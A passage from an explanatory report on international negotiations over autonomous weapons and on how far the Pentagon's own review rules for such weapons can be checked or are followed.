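Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, which argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on this side. The count's title describes them all as supporters, but JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, which is a weaker commitment. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed to new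 military technology.

Existing law applies to these weapons, as Russia argues. It is illegal to attack civilians with any weapon, and a commander who launches a drone into a city is responsible for that decision. But existing rules do not specify how predictable a weapon that searches for targets must be, or whether someone must be able to deactivate it. A binding protocol could specify both, but it might not change what armies do, especially if the United States and Russia did not join.

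Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. During the conference, the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control, and it later said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The UN had hoped for a treaty by 2026, but the experts will now finish their draft at the end of 2028 at the earliest. The same consensus rule will let any member block a binding result.

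### Whether armies follow the rules

Outsiders can read Directive 3000.09 but cannot check how the Pentagon applies it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public does not know which weapons have passed or failed, or how often officials have granted waivers. Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorized fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

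GAO reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon was building AI weapons and other projects without always closely following its own guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Some of the projects GAO examined were for recognizing targets or seeing through camouflage. This finding concerns development, where auditors can interview officials and read documents. Nobody has published a comparable audit of autonomous weapons in combat.

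The Pentagon's schedule will put pressure on the review process. Vincent reports that officials have one year to bring the military's scattered drone programs under the new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to their memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Realistic testing against an adapting enemy and two rounds of senior approval both take time. The deadline gives officials a reason to interpret "sufficient confidence" loosely, though it does not prove that anyone will skip these steps.

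Official positions can also differ from what soldiers do. If the Ukrainian developer's account of the self-targeting drones near Chasiv Yar is true, Ukraine's official position did not prevent the test, and the public learned of it only because someone involved talked about it two years later.

Even perfect compliance would not show that a weapon was safe. The crew that shot down the British Tornado followed its rules, and the investigators concluded that the rules were too weak. Outsiders could judge whether the current rules are better only if they had combat records showing what each weapon was supposed to attack, what it did attack, and whether anyone tried to stop it. The directive requires the Pentagon to collect data on weapons after their initial operational tests, but does not require it to publish the data.
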